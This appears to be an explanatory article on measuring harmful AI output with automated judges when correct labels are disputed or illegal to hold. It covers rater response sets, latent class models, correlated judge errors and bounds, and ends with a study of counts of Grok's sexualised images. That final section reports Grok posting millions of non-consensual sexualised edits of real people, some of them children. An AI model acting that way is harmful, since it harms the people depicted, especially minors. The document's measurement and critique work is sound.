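Most labelling tasks make people choose one answer even when they think two are defensible. Kums and colleagues' experts, for example, left a Nazi-era slogan in the lawful category, and a reader of the dataset can't distinguish that label from a confident one.

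Suppose lawyers label 100 posts, of which 10 are clearly illegal, 60 are clearly lawful and 30 are arguable. When the lawyers have to choose, they call the arguable posts lawful. Judge A also calls the arguable posts lawful, but misses 3 of the clearly illegal posts and flags 4 of the clearly lawful ones. Judge B gets all 70 clear posts right but flags the 30 arguable ones.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
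|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the lawyers' single labels | 93% | 70% |
| Verdicts that a careful lawyer could defend | 93% | 100% |
| Reported rate | 11% | 40% |

An evaluator who relied on the single labels would choose judge A, even though it is the only one that makes indisputable mistakes. The two judges also measure different things. Judge B counts everything that is arguably illegal, while judge A's total comes close to the 10% that is clearly illegal, though partly because its misses and false flags nearly cancel.

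In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) distinguish a rater's *response set*, all the answers the rater considers reasonable, from the single answer the rater gives when forced to choose. They prove that, even if nobody answers by mistake, the single answers reveal the response sets only when the task offers an option for every possible set. For example, if 40% of lawyers answer "illegal", the other 60% may be certain that the post is lawful, or they may all think either answer is reasonable.

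In the researchers' simulations, the usual measures of agreement became unreliable when people and judges resolved doubt in opposite directions, as the lawyers and judge B do. This difference often affected the choice of judge more than raters' accidental errors did. Forcing raters to pick one answer also produced lower estimates of how common a property was than counting the raters who considered it a reasonable description. Collecting three ratings per item instead of one improved the choice of judge more than any other change the researchers tested. But when the options covered every set of answers a rater might consider reasonable, one rating per item worked as well as three forced-choice ratings.

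Guerdan and colleagues then tested five commercial models as judges of toxicity on an existing set of online comments. The human raters could choose an answer that in effect meant "not toxic or hard to say", so nobody knows what share of the raters who chose it would also have accepted "toxic". The researchers tried different assumptions about that share. Under each assumption, they counted a comment as toxic if at least half of the raters would accept that label, and measured how often each judge agreed with the result.

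| Assumed share who would also accept "toxic" | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Mistral Small |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 61% | 6% |
| 20% | 68% | 52% |
| 30% | 55% | 84% |
| 40% | 42% | 100% |

The standard method, which compares each judge with the most common human answer, selected Claude Sonnet 3.5 every time. At an assumed share of 30%, this choice was 34% worse than the best judge. But one of the alternative measures, which uses the response sets, selected Mistral Small at 0%, where Mistral was about 90% worse than Claude. So a more sophisticated measure of agreement doesn't fix the problem if the evaluator has to guess what raters meant. These models are old, and toxicity isn't a legal category, but the difficulty comes from the labels and would affect newer judges too.

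Evaluators can easily avoid this problem when collecting new labels by adding a third answer, "arguable", and telling lawyers to use it whenever both of the others are defensible. In the example with 100 posts, the result would be a range, with 10% clearly illegal and up to 40% arguably so. An evaluator who needs a single number can set a rule, such as counting posts that at least half of the lawyers consider arguably or clearly illegal, but should publish the rule with the number.

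### Images that evaluators may not make or keep

For images of child sexual abuse, the evaluator usually can't collect labels. Making, possessing or sharing such an image is a crime in the UK even if it is AI-generated, so a company that tests its own model may commit an offence if the model produces one. The UK Government's *Crime and Policing Bill Supplementary Delegated Powers Memorandum*, from November 2025, acknowledges that the law prevents companies from running such tests or exposes them to significant legal risk, and that developers therefore can't identify when their safeguards fail. The same problem affects tests for extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent.

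Most companies have had to rely on indirect and imperfect methods, according to the British government's AI Security Institute. One option is to test a nudity detector on lawful images of consenting adults and an age estimator on ordinary portraits, then flag only images that both judges flag. But the nudity detector has then not been tested on children's bodies, and the age estimator may depend on clothes, poses or settings that are missing from the images it needs to judge. The combination would also miss an unknown number of sexualised images of clothed children.

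Lawful images can still reveal a good deal about false flags. An evaluator could measure the combined judge's specificity on nude images of adults with documented ages, including many who are 18 or 19. The judge's sensitivity would remain unknown, but when the harm is rare, that matters less than not knowing the specificity. In the running example, the reported rate is 2.88% and the specificity is 98%, so a sensitivity anywhere from 50% to 100% would give a corrected rate between 0.9% and 1.8%. This range is reliable only to the extent that the test images resemble the lawful images the generator produces.

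Another option is a *hash list*, a list of digital fingerprints of images that the police or a hotline have already confirmed as illegal. Software can compare files with the list without anyone looking at the images. New rules from the UK regulator Ofcom extend this matching to more sites, including pornography services, according to IWF's *Ofcom tightens rules on child sexual abuse imagery*. A match is strong evidence that an image is illegal, but the lack of a match is no evidence that it is lawful. The UK Government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* factsheet explains that a scan against the national police database, which holds millions of files, does not detect illegal images that are not yet in it. A newly generated image will normally be missing from every list, so hashes can't provide the labels needed to measure an image generator's output.

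Evaluators can also write descriptions of images for the judge to classify. This tests whether the judge can apply the legal rule, for instance that an image can be indecent without nudity. It doesn't test whether the judge can detect the relevant details in a picture, because whoever wrote the description has already picked them out.

Working with an authorised hotline comes closest to a real check. The hotline can run the judge on images it lawfully holds and report only how many the judge missed. IWF has long helped technology companies develop and train safety tools. But a hotline's collection comes from public reports and its own searches, and may contain few of the borderline images that a mainstream chatbot produces. The judge's sensitivity could therefore be much lower on the chatbot's images than on the hotline's. Outside researchers also can't re-examine the labels, so they have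 to trust the hotline's reading of the law.

### Authorised testing

The UK has begun to create a legal route for direct tests. Section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, in force since 29 June 2026, allows the Secretary of State to make regulations that give authorised testers a defence. The Act lists the offences that the defence can cover, including those on indecent images of children, extreme pornography, and creating or sharing intimate images of adults without consent.

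The section protects testers only after Parliament has approved the regulations and the Secretary of State has then authorised each tester, with conditions and possibly fees. The regulations can make breaking those conditions a crime punishable by a fine. As of early December 2026, ministers don't appear to have made any such regulations, so an evaluator would need to check the current position before relying on the defence.

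The government named AI developers and charities such as the IWF as possible testers when it announced the plan in *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*. AISI expects only a small number of organisations to qualify and is helping the Home Office design the safeguards.

Even with the regulations in place, some checks of a judge may not qualify. The Act covers activities in connection with testing whether a technology can create prohibited material, or whether someone built or adapted it to do so. Labelling a generator's output during such a test seems to fit. Collecting illegal images from a social network to find out how many its moderation system misses fits less easily, because the network didn't create them.

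How US law treats an AI-generated image depends partly on whether it shows a real child. According to IWF, federal law on child sexual abuse material covers the production of AI images that depict a real child, while prosecutors can use obscenity law against entirely AI-generated ones. A US district court has ruled that the constitution may protect purely private possession of AI-generated material, but not its production. The ruling is of little help to a developer who wants to test an image generator, because the test itself could produce the illegal images.

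## What can be learned about a judge without correct answers?

Even when experts dispute the correct answers, or the law forbids collecting them, an evaluator can have several judges assess the same items and study how often they agree. *Latent class models* use the pattern of agreement to estimate both the judges' error rates and the true share of illegal items. The latent, or hidden, class is whether each item is illegal or lawful. Medical researchers use these models because they often have to check a new test against an older one that also makes mistakes.

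### Counting facts and unknowns

Two judges can respond to an image in four ways: both flag it, only the first does, only the second does, or neither does. The shares of images with each pattern add up to 100%, so any three determine the fourth. The evaluator therefore has three independent numbers but five unknowns (the true rate and each judge's sensitivity and specificity), so many combinations of values fit the same data.

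Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, solved this by applying both tests to two populations with different true rates, which gives six facts. If each test has the same error rates in both populations, there are also six unknowns, because the second population adds only its own true rate. Adding a third judge also works. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* explains that three judges can produce eight patterns, which give seven facts for seven unknowns.

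Hui and Walter tried their method on two skin tests for tuberculosis, using results from 555 people in a US school district and 1,322 in a sanatorium study. They estimated that 2.7% of the school district group and 71.7% of the sanatorium group had tuberculosis, and that the first test missed 3.4% of cases and the second 3.1%. Among 362 sanatorium patients whose tuberculosis had been confirmed by laboratory culture, the tests missed 3.0% and 3.3%, close to the estimates.

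The equations nearly always have a second, mirror-image solution. A true rate of 1% and a judge with 90% sensitivity and 98% specificity produce the same reported rate as a true rate of 99% and a judge with 2% sensitivity and 10% specificity. Adding more judges doesn't remove this ambiguity, so the evaluator has to assume that the judges do better than chance.

The assumption of equal error rates in both populations is harder to defend. Suppose 1% of images from ordinary prompts are illegal, compared with 10% of images from prompts for sexualised pictures. Two judges err independently, and each catches 90% of the illegal images in both sets. But the lawful images in the second set are harder to judge, so each judge's specificity is 98% in the first set and 95% in the second. The method would then estimate illegal rates of 1.7% and 17.6%, instead of 1% and 10%. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of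 LLM Agents* (2026) warns of the same problem when an evaluator assumes that a judge's error rates on one AI agent also apply to another.

### The Dawid–Skene method

The best-known procedure for calculating such estimates comes from Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, who wanted to measure errors in patient records when nobody knew the correct entry. Applied to judges, it works like this:

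1. Guess each item's class, for example by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as correct, and calculate the true rate and each judge's sensitivity and specificity.
3. Use those figures to calculate the probability that each item is illegal, given which judges flagged it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, now counting an item with a 70% probability as 0.7 of an illegal item and 0.3 of a lawful one, until the figures stop changing.

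As an example of step 3, take three judges with the error rates from the running example and a true rate of 1%. If two of them flag an image and the third doesn't, the odds that it is illegal are

(1 / 99) × (0.90 / 0.02) × (0.90 / 0.02) × (0.10 / 0.98) = 2.09

or a probability of 68%. With one flag the probability is 0.5%, and with three it is 99.9%. If one judge were more accurate than the others, its verdicts would count for more, which a majority vote doesn't allow.

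Dawid and Skene call the procedure "slow but sure". It finds the error rates that best fit the judges' verdicts, but these can be far from the true rates if the judges' errors aren't independent.

### When judges share mistakes

Independence here means that, among lawful images, one judge flagging an image does not change the probability that another judge flags it, and that the same holds among illegal images. *Evaluation of three 3ABC ELISAs for foot-and-mouth disease non-structural antibodies*, a veterinary study, lists this among the requirements of Hui and Walter's method. Hui and Walter considered this assumption reasonable for tests that work in unrelated ways, such as an X-ray and a blood test. Two AI models that classify the same photograph are much more alike, and both may mistake the same young-looking adult for a minor.

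Suppose three judges, each with 90% sensitivity and 98% specificity, check the 10,000 images in the running example. The table compares two cases. In the first, all their errors are independent. In the second, all three wrongly flag the same 198 lawful images but still miss illegal ones independently.

| | Independent errors | Same false flags |
|---|---|---|
| Images flagged by all three | 73 | 271 |
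| Images flagged by two | 36 | 24 |
| Images flagged by one | 573 | 3 |
| Images flagged by none | 9,318 | 9,702 |
| Estimated true rate | 1% | 2.96% |
| Estimated sensitivity | 90% | 97% |
| Estimated specificity | 98% | 99.99% |

Each judge flags 288 images in both cases. When the false flags coincide, the judges agree so often that a latent class model makes them look almost perfect. Its estimate of the true rate is even less accurate than the uncorrected 2.88%.

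Language models share many mistakes. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two answers. On 400 pairs from a general benchmark, the three were right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. On 300 pairs from a safety dataset, the correlation was 0.60, and a majority vote was right less often (68%) than the average single judge (71%).

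The survey-sampling formula for repeated images from one prompt also works for judges. Three judges with a correlation of 0.60 have an effective number of 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.60), or about 1.4 independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation cannot raise this above 1 / 0.60, or about 1.7.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine somewhat older models on whether one sentence follows from another, and found that they were worth about 2.2 independent judges. The nine agreed on 319 of 1,000 items but were wrong on 9.1% of these, compared with the 0.02% expected from independent judges. The Dawid–Skene method was right on 70.7% of all items, slightly less than a simple majority vote at 72.0%. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, so some of these "errors" may be defensible answers. But on items where at least 80% of people agreed, the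 nine models were still worth only 2.7 independent judges.

Unanimous mistakes are especially hard to find. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) points out that a common measure of disagreement is zero whenever a panel is unanimous, whether it is right or wrong. An evaluator who sends only disputed items to human experts would therefore miss these errors.

Choosing judges from different companies may not help much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were substantially more alike among models from the same developer, but also among more accurate models. In Kohli's study, the three pairs with the most similar errors all combined models from different companies. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different companies and 0.40 between three of Google's Gemini models.

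Mixing strong and weak models worked better, since the correlation between the leading models and small open ones was only 0.07. On the safety data, the majority vote of six leading and five small models was right 71.3% of the time, but the eleven judges were still equivalent to only about three independent ones.

An evaluator can also include the shared errors in the statistical model, as *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) does, but this adds unknowns. Four judges give 15 facts for nine unknowns, six more than needed. But they form six pairs, and each pair can have one correlation on illegal items and another on lawful ones, which would add 12 unknowns. The evaluator therefore has to assume something about which judges share errors, or measure the shared errors on labelled items. Hossain and colleagues recommend a small set of trusted labels for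 this purpose.

### One judge asked many times

Asking one judge about each item several times is easier than finding more judges. If the repeated verdicts were independent, three per item would be enough for a latent class model. But a judge tends to flag some lawful images nearly every time and others almost never, so its repeated verdicts are usually not independent.

*Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (Zhang and Martinez, 2025) tested this with seven open models and three prompts. The models judged whether answers to reasoning questions matched a reference answer, ten times for each of 250 items, which produced 52,500 verdicts. On the 150 items from the easier dataset, the correlation between two verdicts on the same item ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, depending on the model and prompt. Ten verdicts therefore gave only as much information as 1.07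 to 1.81 independent verdicts.

The standard latent class model ignores this correlation. In all 42 combinations of model, prompt and dataset, its 95% interval for the false positive rate excluded the rate calculated from human labels, and it underestimated the judge's total error.

Zhang and Martinez instead propose a *beta-binomial* model, in which each item has its own chance of being flagged, drawn from a beta distribution (a flexible curve between 0 and 1). The model adds only one unknown, the correlation between verdicts on the same item, but this raises the minimum number of verdicts per item from three to five. With four, quite different situations can produce exactly the same pattern of verdicts. In one of their examples, the true rate is 50% in one situation and 25% in the other, and the error rates and correlations also differ.

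The new model's intervals contained the human-based false positive rate in 19 of 21 cases on the easier dataset and 12 of 21 on the harder one. They were wide, averaging 53 percentage points on the easier dataset, compared with 4 for the standard model. In a simulation with a true rate of 30% and a correlation of 0.90, the new model's average estimate was 38%, and its 95% interval contained the true rate only 44% of the time. This weakness matters in practice because six of the seven real judges had correlations above 0.7 with the main prompt.

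The estimates were most accurate for judges with a high Youden's J. The estimated true rate was wrong by an average of 2.7 percentage points when J was above 0.8, and by 33.5 points when J was below 0.2. An error of 2.7 points was small for these two datasets, in which 24% and 49% of the answers were correct, but it would be larger than the true rate of a harm that occurs in 1% of cases.

A few reference labels can help more than many repeated verdicts. For judges that did better than chance, labelling 10% of the items cut the average error in estimating the true rate from 12.2 points to 2.7. The researchers chose the labelled items to match the overall share of correct answers, so a random sample would help somewhat less.

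### Bounds instead of estimates

An evaluator who can't estimate a judge's specificity may still be confident that it is at least some value, s. For a given true rate, the reported rate is then highest if the judge catches every illegal item and has a specificity of exactly s. Rearranging the formula for the reported rate gives a lower bound:

true rate ≥ (reported rate + s − 1) / s

If the sensitivity is at least a, there is also an upper bound, because the judge must have flagged at least that share of the illegal items:

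true rate ≤ reported rate / a

Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026) show in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* that these bounds hold however strongly the judges' errors are correlated. They also prove that without outside information about the errors, or an assumption such as independence, any true rate from 0% to 100% is consistent with the verdicts. Even judges that agree perfectly might all be responding to something unrelated to the true class.

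Their example uses 1,000 chatbot responses, of which experts considered 65% toxic. GPT-4 flagged 56.2%. If its sensitivity and specificity are at least their measured values of 79.5% and 87.1%, the true rate must be between 49.7% and 70.7%. Allowing for uncertainty in those two values widens the range to between 46.8% and 74.4%. Adding two weaker judges didn't narrow the range. Using only the number of judges that flagged each response, and not which ones, widened the first range to between 34.8% and 73.1%.

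For a rare harm, the lower bound depends heavily on the minimum specificity s. In the running example, with a reported rate of 2.88%, a minimum specificity of 98% gives a lower bound of 0.90%, close to the true rate of 1%. With a minimum of 97.5%, the bound drops to 0.39%, and with 97% it is zero, because false flags could account for the entire reported rate. An evaluator who wrongly assumed a minimum of 99% would get a lower bound of 1.9%, almost twice the true rate.

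The evaluator needs many lawful images to support such a minimum specificity. If the judge flags 10 of 500, the evaluator can be 95% confident only that the specificity is at least 96.6%, so the lower bound on the true rate is zero. If it flags 200 of 10,000, the minimum specificity is about 97.75% and the lower bound is about 0.6%. But the evaluator needs no illegal images for this, which makes the lower bound especially useful for child sexual abuse material. The upper bound requires a minimum sensitivity. If the minimum is 90%, the true rate in the running example is at most 3.2%.

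Chen, Rambachan and Tamer give another lower bound that needs labels only for flagged items. If experts check a random sample of the 288 flagged images and can be confident that at least 25% of the 288 are illegal, the true rate is at least 0.25 × 2.88%, or 0.72%.

Evaluators who have some labels can combine them with limits on how bad the judge could be. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* found that such limits made estimates more precise, especially when labels were scarce, but added a small bias. When the available labels don't cover the material being measured, *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* recommends reporting a range of possible values instead of a corrected rate.

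### Successful appeals as a lower bound

A platform that removes posts automatically already has some evidence of its mistakes from successful appeals. People who appeal aren't typical, so the share of appeals that succeed is a poor estimate of the share of removals that were wrong. But the platform admits a mistake each time it restores a post on appeal, so the number of successful appeals is a lower bound on the number of wrongful removals.

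*Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026), a theoretical paper from Meta, uses this to check whether a platform has met its published targets. The paper does not test the method on real data. In its example, a platform removes a million posts and has declared that at most 3% of its removals will be wrong. It later reverses 47,000 removals, or 4.7%. The platform has therefore missed its target, even without counting wrongful removals that nobody appealed.

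Some reversals may be mistakes or goodwill gestures, but the conclusion holds as long as more than 30,000 of the 47,000 are genuine. It therefore fails only if about 36.2% or more of the reversals are not genuine. The platform doesn't have to wait for every appeal, because once 30,001 genuine reversals have come in, later appeals can't undo the finding.

The check depends on several assumptions:

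- Every reversal belongs to the million removals and counts only once. A log that also includes posts restored after a software fault would inflate the number.
- The second reviewer sees the same evidence and applies the same policy just as strictly. A platform that restores posts whenever it is in doubt breaks this assumption.
- The platform set the target in advance, for this particular group of removals, and did not calculate it from appeals.

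"Wrong" here means wrong under the platform's own policy, so a successful appeal doesn't show that the post was lawful. The check also needs a declared target, which EU disclosure rules don't require.

Passing the check doesn't show that the removals were correct, because users may not know that they can appeal, or the reviewers may misapply the policy in the same way as the automated system. A platform could also pass by rejecting more appeals. If users can appeal only 2% of removals, reversals can't exceed 2%, so the platform will meet a 3% target however many removals were wrong. Agarwal and colleagues want platforms to report such a result as "uninformative" rather than clean.

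User reports similarly put an upper limit on sensitivity. Suppose the platform removes a million posts and later confirms, after reports, that it had wrongly left up another 140,000. Even if every removal was right, it caught at most 1,000,000 of 1,140,000 violating posts, or 87.7%. This limit holds only if the million includes every violating post removed in the area being checked, whichever system removed it.

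Comparing successful appeals with an audit can reveal a problem with the audit or the records, but it reveals little about the quality of the removals. Suppose a platform has experts check a sample of removals, calculates an upper confidence limit for the number of wrongful ones, and raises an alarm if successful appeals exceed that limit. If the removals get worse, a sound audit will find more errors and the limit will rise too. Agarwal and colleagues show that, if their assumptions hold, the alarm can go off only when the audit's limit is too low.

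### Planted items and reworded questions

An evaluator can also mix items with known answers into the material the judge sees. If the judge catches all 30 planted violations, the evaluator can be 95% confident that the judge's sensitivity is at least 90% for violations of that kind. However, planted items are often clearer than real ones, and a judge may have seen them in training if they come from a public dataset. If the evaluator cannot use illegal images, it can plant only lawful ones, which test for false flags.

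Planted items are especially good for finding a broken process. In the ordering system that Zhang and colleagues studied, the language model could file problems only under intent, brand voice or personalisation. It filed 113 of its 114 notes about the shopping cart or order confirmation under brand voice, and the automated check ignored all of them. A few planted conversations with a wrong order could have exposed this before anyone relied on the reported rate of zero.

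Rewording the question can reveal a judge's errors without any known answers. If a judge gives opposite verdicts on the same image under two wordings that mean the same thing, one verdict must be wrong. If this happens for 6% of images, the two wordings have an average error rate of at least 3%. In a set where 1% of images are illegal, that would mean more errors than illegal images. This method only works if the wordings have the same legal meaning. "Is this person under 18?" and "Does this person look like a child?" can have different correct answers.

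A judge can be perfectly consistent and still wrong, for example if it never flags anything. The smallest model that Zhang and Martinez tested accepted 79% of wrong answers on the easier dataset with the main prompt, yet its verdicts were so repetitive that ten were worth only 1.12 independent ones. Rewording the prompt can also fail to remove mistakes that several models share. When Kohli reworded it for all nine judges, the effective number of independent judges barely changed, from 2.18 to 2.17. It fell to 1.94 when the judges reasoned step by step before answering.

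## How well did the counts of Grok's sexualised images measure illegal images?

Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, has a public account on the social network X. Users can ask it to edit a photograph, and it posts the result publicly. In late December 2025, users began sending it large numbers of requests to undress people or put them in bikinis. In the New York Times article *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) report that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days from 31 December, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before. X limited the feature to paying users on 8 or 9 January, and about a week later it announced a block on edits that put real people in revealing clothes.

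The New York Times, AI Forensics (a European non-profit) and the Center for Countering Digital Hate (a campaign group) used automated judges to estimate how many of the images were sexualised. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026) describes AI Forensics' count. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces the Center's results, and Red Hot Cyber's *The Grok scandal* (2026) describes the Center's method.

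| | AI Forensics | New York Times | The Center |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 25 December to 1 January | 1 to 7 January | 29 December to 8 or 9 January |
| Images judged | 20,000 | 525,000 | 20,000, drawn at random from about 4.6 million |
| Judge | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | One model to find women, another to find sexual content | GPT-4.1-mini |
| Category | People in minimal attire, such as underwear or bikinis | Sexualised images of women | Photorealistic sexualised images of anyone |
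| Human check | 100 images, plus those of apparent minors | A selection | All images flagged as showing children |
| Main result | 53% | At least 41%, or 1.8 million | 65%, or 3 million |
| Children | 2% apparently 18 or younger, in any clothing | No separate count | 101 images, extrapolated to about 23,000 |

### Why the shares differ

Part of the gap between the New York Times figure of 41% and the Center's 65% arises because the Times counted only sexualised images of women. Of the images that AI Forensics classed as showing minimal attire, 81% showed women. These made up about 43% of all its images, close to the Times figure. If the Center's sexualised images had the same share of women, sexualised images of women would make up about 53% of its sample. Leaving out men would then explain roughly half the gap.

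Different definitions probably explain much of the rest. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* quotes the Center's definition, which covers sexual positions, angles or situations, sexual fluids, and anyone in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing. An image of a fully dressed person in a sexual pose fits this definition but doesn't count as showing someone in minimal attire.

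The New York Times counted an image only if both of its models flagged it, so it would miss relevant images that only one model flagged. If each model had caught 90% of the relevant images and their errors were independent, both would have flagged 81% of them, and a reported 41% would mean a true share of about 51%. This fits the description of 41% as a conservative estimate. But Conger and colleagues give no error rates for either model, so "at least" is their judgment, not a calculated lower bound.

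The counts also cover different periods. Six of the eight days AI Forensics covered fell before the surge of 31 December. Its 20,000 images came from 8,500 users, and Bouchaud doesn't claim they represent everything Grok produced.

Other early counts varied even more. According to DW, Reuters counted 102 requests in ten minutes to put people in bikinis, or about 610 an hour. *Grok’d*, by the Centre for Information Resilience, found just over 1,600 requests in one hour on 7 January, but it searched by keyword, so its figure is not a total. Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reported that the researcher Genevieve Oh counted about 6,700 sexually suggestive or nudifying images an hour over a full day. Oh put the sexualised share at 85%, according to TechSpot. The Center's estimate works out at about 11,400 images an hour.

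### How far off could 3 million be?

The Center's judge flagged 12,995 of the 20,000 sampled images. Each sampled image represents about 231 posted images, which gives the estimate of 3 million. The range from sampling error alone is 64.3% to 65.6% of posted images, or 2.97 to 3.03 million.

Judge error creates far more uncertainty than sampling error. Red Hot Cyber reports that the judge had an F1 score of 95%, which could mean perfect precision and 90.5% sensitivity, the reverse, or anything in between. As shown earlier, the reported rate divided by the true rate equals sensitivity divided by precision. If that F1 held for the images in the sample, the true share was between about 59% and 72%, or 2.7 to 3.3 million images. This range is ten times as wide as the sampling interval, even without including uncertainty about the F1 itself.

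The New York Times's much larger sample helps little for the same reason. If its 525,000 images were a random sample, the margin of sampling error would be only about 0.13 percentage points, but readers can't calculate the judge error from what it published. AI Forensics confirmed its figures for minimal attire by looking at 100 images, a sample so small that a share of 53% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points.

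A later measurement gives better evidence that the AI Forensics judge wasn't badly wrong. AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) reports that the share of images showing minimal attire had dropped below 10% by 13 and 14 January. A judge that does better than chance can't have a false positive rate above the share of images it flags, so this judge's was under 10%. If AI Forensics used the same judge both times and the judge's specificity didn't change, the lower-bound formula from the previous section implies that at least (0.53 − 0.10) / 0.90, or 48%, of the earlier images really showed someone in minimal attire.

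### The 101 images of children

The Center's figure for children is more reliable than its 3 million in one respect. According to Red Hot Cyber, people looked at every image that the judge had flagged as showing a child and confirmed that the subject was clearly a minor, which removes most false flags. Allowing for sampling error, the estimated total is between roughly 19,000 and 28,000.

The F1 of 95% measures how well the judge recognised sexualised images, fewer than 1% of which showed children. It does not measure the accuracy of the count of images showing children. A judge could recognise every sexualised image, mistake every child for an adult and still have an F1 of 100%.

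Checking only flagged images can't show how many the judge missed. If it caught 80% of the sexualised images of children, the sample contained about 126 and the total would be about 29,000. If it caught half, the total would be about 47,000. Where the law allowed it, reviewers could have limited this uncertainty by checking 1,000 of the other 12,894 sexualised images, which would have taken under three hours at ten seconds each. If they had found no children, the rule of three would have put the number missed among the 12,894 below about 39.

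A spokesperson for the Center said in South West Londoner's *Concerns rise over online harm after data reveals scale of sexualised images* that the estimates came from "a manually reviewed, representative sample", which readers could take to mean that people had reviewed all 20,000 images. MLex's *X's Grok chatbot generated 3 million sexualized deepfakes in 11 days* (2026) describes the method more precisely, as AI-assisted classification with manual review.

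The timing of the collection also affects the count. Engadget reports that 29% of the 101 images were still accessible on X on 15 January. If the Center had counted only what was accessible that day, it would have found about 29 images and estimated 6,700 instead of 23,000. The 101 also excludes any images that X removed before the Center collected its sample.

AI Forensics' figure of 2% covers everyone who looked 18 or younger, whatever they were wearing. That includes 18-year-olds, who are legally adults, so the figure does not measure how many images were illegal. Half of the women in the images looked 22 or younger, so many were close to the legal threshold. If Gemini had wrongly judged just 1% of the women to be 18 or younger, those errors would account for about 140 of the roughly 400 images it flagged.

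Bouchaud then examined the flagged images by hand and found 30 of "young, sometimes very young, women/girls in minimal attire". That is 0.15% of the sample, so treating the 2% as the share of sexualised children would overestimate that share by a factor of about 13.

The Center's share of 0.5% is more than three times Bouchaud's 0.15%, a difference too large for chance to explain in samples of this size. The surge may have brought more such images, the Center's definition is wider, and Gemini may have missed more children than GPT-4.1-mini did. Applying Bouchaud's share to the Center's 4.6 million images would give about 6,900 images instead of 23,000. Both figures count images, not children, and several users sometimes asked for edits of the same child's photograph.

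### From sexualised adults to intimate images without consent

Most of the sexualised images showed adults, so the main offence to consider in England and Wales is sharing an intimate image without consent. CIR explains that this offence covers images of exposed genitals, breasts or buttocks, including those visible through transparent or wet clothing or covered only by underwear. An ordinary opaque bikini doesn't clearly fit that description. The Center put swimwear and underwear in one category, so readers can't tell from its total how many images showed each.

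None of the three judges assessed consent. The Center didn't consider the users' requests either, so its 3 million images include both edited photographs of real people and images that Grok generated from a text description. The second kind may not show a real person.

There is strong circumstantial evidence that many of the people shown hadn't agreed to the images. Bouchaud found that 95.3% of posts mentioning Grok were replies, and that 97.5% of those replies were to someone else's post. But these percentages cover all mentions of Grok, perhaps only a quarter of which asked for images. They also don't show who had agreed, or who was joining in a joke, as Musk did by sharing a picture of himself in a bikini.

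The missing facts matter much more than the judge's errors. If 60% of the 3 million images met the legal definition of an intimate state, and 90% of those showed a real person who didn't consent, 1.62 million images would meet both conditions. If the shares were 10% and 50%, the total would be 150,000. The Center's data can't rule out either figure.

No single country's law covers all the images. Of the 20 most active accounts in its data, CIR placed only one in the UK, and others in the United States, India, Egypt and Brazil. The English offence of creating fake intimate images of adults was also not yet in force when the images were made, so under English law an image of an adult could be illegal to share but not to make.

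### From sexualised children to child sexual abuse material

The Center's check comes closer to the law on age than on indecency. Under English law, what counts is the impression of age that a realistic AI image gives, which is close to what the reviewers confirmed. But "clearly a minor" excludes teenagers who could pass for adults, and their real age can matter legally, for example under the US provision on identifiable minors. There are probably many such cases, since most of the examples Bouchaud describes involved teenagers who had posted pictures of themselves.

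It is much less certain whether the 101 images are indecent. The Center's examples include a child's "before-school selfie" that Grok turned into a picture of her in a bikini, and an image of six young girls in micro bikinis. These meet the Center's definition of sexualised, but a jury would have to decide whether they were indecent. The least severe criminal category in the Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* involves nude, partly nude or topless sexual posing, so a picture in swimwear doesn't automatically belong there. But Bouchaud describes edits of one teenager's photograph that were plainly sexual, although the person wasn't nude.

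The table shows how the estimate changes if only some of the 101 images meet the legal test.

| Illegal images among the 101 | Estimated total on X | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 101 | 23,300 | 19,000 to 28,000 |
| 50 | 11,600 | 8,600 to 15,200 |
| 10 | 2,300 | 1,100 to 4,200 |

The Center estimated another 9,900 sexualised images of children in cartoon styles, mostly anime, and left them out of the 23,000. Each sampled image represented 231 posted ones, so this estimate rests on about 43 sampled images. England and Wales have a separate offence for some non-photographic images of children, so a full count of illegal images would require assessing the cartoon images too.

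IWF's *Our Methodology and Data Standards* explains that the hotline's analysts assess every image against the criminal threshold before recording it as criminal. The 8,029 AI images and videos that the IWF confirmed in 2025 are therefore individual items that analysts found and judged illegal, whereas the Center's 23,000 is an extrapolation from sexualised images. It is misleading to compare the two figures and conclude that Grok produced almost three times a year's total in 11 days.

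### Which conclusions hold up

None of these objections overturns the conclusion that Grok posted sexualised images on a huge scale. The three main counts used different judges, samples and definitions, but in each count the judges classed a large share of the images as sexualised. Even if half of the New York Times' 1.8 million images were wrongly flagged, 900,000 would remain.

We can also safely conclude that some of the images sexualised children, because people at two organisations looked at them. IWF's *AI tool Grok used to create child sexual abuse imagery, watchdog says* (2026) reports that analysts confirmed criminal images of children aged 11 to 13 that appeared to come from Grok. But the forum users who boasted of making such images said they used Grok Imagine, which is also available outside X, so the IWF's finding doesn't confirm that any of the Center's 101 images were criminal.

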